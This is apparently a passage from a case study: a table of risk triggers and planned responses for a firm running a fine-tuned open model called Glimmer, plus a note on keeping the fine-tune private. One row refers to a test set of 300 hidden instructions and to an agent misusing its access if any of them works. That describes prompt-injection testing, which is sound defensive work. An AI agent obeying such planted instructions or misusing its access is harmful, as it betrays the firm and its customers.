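|---|---|
| Someone reports a flaw that lets outsiders take over the software running the model | Disconnect the server that day, install the fix, repeat the tests |
| Any of the 300 hidden instructions works | Find out why, and remove the agent's access to whatever it misused |
| Meta's next model is closed or has unacceptable terms | Keep Glimmer and look at other developers' models in June |
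| A customer bans models from a certain country or company | Check the ancestry of every model and switch if necessary |
| A larger company offers to buy the firm | Reread every licence and supply contract before signing |
| A new model solves at least 20 more of the 200 tasks | Bring the June comparison forward |

The firm keeps its fine-tuned version private. Other programmers might find it useful, but it could reproduce customers' code, and the firm couldn't take it back after releasing it.
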